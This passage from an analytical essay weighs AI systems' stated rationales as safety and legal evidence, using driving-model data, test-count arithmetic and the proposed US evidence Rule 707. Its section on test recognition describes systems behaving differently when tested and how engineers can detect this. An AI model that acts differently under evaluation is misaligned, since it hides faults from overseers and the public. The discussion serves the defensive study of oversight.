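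Yu and colleagues' counts for Alpamayo 1.5 make it possible to calculate how strong a comparison of reason with action is as evidence. Among the 100 trajectories with a reliable sentence, 7 of the 26 mismatched ones and 2 of the 74 matched ones were unsafe, so there were 9 unsafe trajectories and 91 safe ones. The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = share of unsafe trajectories with the sign ÷ share of safe trajectories with the sign*

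- **For a mismatch:** (7/9) ÷ (19/91) = 0.778 ÷ 0.209, or about 3.7.
- **For a match:** (2/9) ÷ (72/91) = 0.222 ÷ 0.791, or about 0.28.

Before looking at the sentence, an engineer would put the chance that a trajectory is unsafe at 9 percent, or odds of 9 to 91. A mismatch multiplies the odds by 3.7, which raises the probability to 27 percent, and a match multiplies them by 0.28, which lowers it to 2.7 percent.

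These results reproduce 7 out of 26 and 2 out of 74 because the 9 percent comes from the same sample. The ratios become useful when the share of unsafe trajectories is different. If one trajectory in 1,000 is unsafe in ordinary traffic, a mismatch raises the probability that a trajectory is unsafe from 0.1 to about 0.37 percent, and a match lowers it to about 0.03 percent. More than 99 percent of mismatched trajectories would still be safe. A car should not make an emergency stop on that evidence, but an engineer might well look at the recording.

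The ratios are rough, because they would be 3.2 and 0.42 if one of the seven unsafe mismatches had been a match. They may not hold for ordinary traffic, and they apply only to sentences that people had already judged reliable.

Still, the sentences did add some information. Yu and colleagues' best automatic monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so it flagged unsafe trajectories at 3.9 times the rate of safe ones. A simple alarm that did not use the sentence and checked for other road users within two seconds' reach flagged 4 of the 9 and 33 of the 91, or 1.2 times the rate. They caution that better monitors of that kind might catch more.

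### Why 299 tests

A company that wants to cite its rationales in a safety case has to show how rarely they are wrong. Suppose it wants to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent would fail an intervention test. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of *n* independent tests all passing would be 0.99ⁿ. The company needs enough tests to make such luck unlikely:

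*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07*

It therefore needs 299 tests without a failure. (The 3/*n* rule gives 300.) With one failure it would need 473 tests in all, and to support a rate below 0.1 percent it would need 2,995 without any. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The tests are independent.** If 299 video frames come from one drive past the same school, they are closer to one test than to 299.
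- **The cases resemble those in use.** Alpamayo's sentences were much less reliable for lane changes than for keeping in lane, so a sample dominated by straight roads would hide the problem. A company that wants the claim to hold separately for six manoeuvres needs 299 tests for each, or 1,794.
- **The test catches every failure.** If it catches only half of the false reasons, 299 passes support a rate below 2 percent, not 1 percent.
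- **The system stays the same.** An update ends the claim until someone retests.
- **The company reports every batch.** With a true failure rate of 1 percent, each batch of 299 has about a 5 percent chance of passing. A company that tried 14 batches would have an even chance of getting one clean result to show the regulator.

The result is also about the rationales, not the robot or car. A system could pass all 299 tests by accurately reporting bad reasons.

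### Should a rationale that exposes a fault count for more?

If a language model's adverse rationales deserve more weight, the reason must differ from the one that applies to people. Many people find an admission more believable than a boast because a person who admits a fault usually has something to lose. A model isn't known to have a comparable motive to hide its faults, and it can invent a fault as easily as a virtue.

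In Yu and colleagues' figures, a mismatch multiplies the odds of danger by 3.7 and a match divides them by about 3.6 (1 ÷ 0.28), so adverse and reassuring signs are almost equally informative. A mismatch is not quite the same as a rationale that names a bad reason, but it is the closest thing anyone has measured against danger. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 decisions, by contrast, a rationale that suggested a bad reason multiplied the odds by 200, while a reassuring one multiplied them by only 0.8, because the rationales seldom raised false alarms and missed most of the faults. Measurement would be needed to show whether a real system behaves like that.

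There are better arguments for treating adverse and favourable rationales differently. First, "The robot brakes for pedestrians throughout this district" is a general claim, so one confirmed case of braking for a painted line instead is enough to damage it, while one more rationale that mentions a pedestrian barely supports it. Second, an engineer who wrongly believes an adverse rationale wastes a few hours of the company's time on tests, but someone may die if a regulator wrongly believes a favourable one. In Yu and colleagues' sample, one trajectory in 37 was still unsafe after a match, which is far too many for a car.

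A company also chooses which rationales to put in a safety case and may have trained its model to write convincing ones. Both practices make favourable rationales more common whether or not the system is safe, which weakens them as evidence. Adverse rationales are not weakened in this way, because the company has no similar reason to produce them.

But giving an adverse rationale more weight should mean that the company has to investigate it, not that the regulator treats the fault as proved. If the regulator did treat it as proved, the company would have a reason to train the system not to produce such rationales. A regulator could instead penalize a company heavily for ignoring an adverse rationale, but not for the rationale itself.

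### A proposed rule for US courts

American judges have been drafting a rule for a similar problem. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert witnesses must show that their methods are reliable. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent a party from avoiding this requirement by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of an AI report in a malpractice case that concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis.

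The proposal is not law and may never be. It was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts such rules for the federal courts, decided not to advance it. The committee revised the text and planned to have experts in technology and law examine it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

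Under the revised text, a party offering AI output without an expert witness at trial would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Suppose a car hits a cyclist, and the manufacturer offers the car's own sentence, "braking for the cyclist", to prove that the car reacted to him. A human crash expert who drew that conclusion would have to explain how they reached it. Under the revised rule, the manufacturer would probably have to explain how the car reached it, and saying that the car wrote the sentence would not be enough.

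In its notes, the committee suggests that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access. A safety regulator would need similar information. The committee also worries that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. That is true at trial, but an intervention test before trial partly serves the same purpose, because testers give the system a changed version of the facts and observe its response.

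The rule would admit output that nobody can explain if studies show a low error rate. This works for a system that compares two photographs, because researchers can independently check whether they show the same person. A low error rate is harder to demonstrate for a model's rationales, because researchers have to establish the cause of the model's output case by case through intervention tests.

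The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

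The comparison with regulation is limited because a safety case doesn't automatically have an opponent. In court, the opposing party has a strong incentive to challenge the manufacturer's evidence, and the revised rule requires notice so that they can prepare. When a company submits a safety case, the regulator has to challenge the evidence itself or appoint someone who will.

### Secrecy, cost and systems that recognise tests

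**Trade secrets.** Companies will object that testing exposes how their systems work. This objection is mostly weak for intervention tests, because an assessor can submit altered inputs and record the outputs while the model stays on the company's computers. A competitor would learn almost nothing about the design from a published result such as "the cited reason was not the cause in 14 of 299 tests". The objection has more force when the evidence concerns training methods, as at Anthropic. Even then, the company can show the evidence to a regulator without publishing it. METR uses six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR 2026). A regulator can also compel disclosure, whereas METR had to ask for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,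 accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggests that Congress demand the full version.

The cost of corroboration varies widely. For the loan tool, 299 tests, run twice each at 2 cents a run, come to about €12. Someone also has to decide which fact to change and what the rationale implies should happen, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per case. A review like METR's takes 27 or 28 person-weeks, which is minor for a leading AI company but could ruin a small maker of medical software. That is a good reason to scale the requirement to the harm at stake. A company can also avoid the cost by not citing rationales as evidence.

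**Test recognition.** Engineers can best protect against a system that behaves differently in tests by building the tests from recorded operation, so that the unaltered half of each pair is something the system really encountered. Edited images may still look artificial. Engineers can measure the effect of this by making an irrelevant edit with the same tools, such as erasing a litter bin instead of the pedestrian, and checking whether the output changes. Or they can search the records for two real moments that differ in little except the cited cause. Such pairs are never perfectly matched, but they contain no edits for the system to detect. None of these methods would expose a system that behaved differently for reasons the engineers hadn't thought of, so the company would have to keep rerunning a sample of cases after approval. The regulator should treat a gap between the failure rates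 before and after approval as a fault in itself.

### A graded rule

A regulator could decide how a rationale may be used based on how well it has been corroborated, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it.

| Permitted use | What the rationale needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Nothing | "Slowing for the painted line" obliges the robot company to run tests |
| Supporting evidence | Intervention tests on the same version, in conditions like those of use, confirmed by an assessor with access and no stake | Tested sentences support the claim that the robots brake for pedestrians, alongside braking and detection trials |
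| Sole evidence | A use where a mistake does little harm and someone can easily correct it | A robot tells a customer that a closed road delayed a parcel |

Under this rule, a rationale could never be the only evidence that a system is safe or of why an accident happened. However good the system's rationales are on average, an accident investigator would have to rerun that particular event. A bank that owes someone like Marta an explanation could use the tool's sentence as a draft, but would have to confirm the reason before sending it.

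A stricter version would admit rationales only as leads to investigate. Its supporters could argue that once engineers have shown by experiment that the robots brake for pedestrians and not for painted lines, the rationales add nothing, so the safety case need only cite the experiments. This version would also spare assessors text that may sway them without informing them, and would remove one incentive to train models to sound reassuring.

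That argument leaves out the cases nobody tests. Engineers might run a few thousand experiments while the fleet brakes millions of times. If the experiments show that fewer than 1 percent of the sentences are wrong, the company can use the sentences from untested cases to estimate how often its robots brake for each reason in ordinary service and to notice if the pattern changes, which no set of trials can show. But these estimates work only for reasons much more common than the errors. If one sentence in 100 may be wrong, the sentences cannot establish that painted lines account for fewer than one in 1,000 braking events.

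A looser rule would accept rationales as supporting evidence if their average scores were good, without intervention tests. That is fair for low-risk uses. The argument for it is strongest for end-to-end driving models, which may leave no other readable record of what the system took an object to be. But in a car, the lack of another record makes an untested rationale more dangerous, because no other record would reveal an error. A demanding rule might also lead companies to switch rationales off, and regulators would then lose the leads that rationales provide. Regulators can address this risk by requiring any system that produced rationales during development to keep producing them in service.

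The choice between the graded and the stricter rule depends mostly on the regulator's capacity. Regulators that can rerun the system, or send someone to do it, can give tested rationales some credit. Those without staff or access should use the rationales only as leads, because they would be relying entirely on the company's word that the tests took place.
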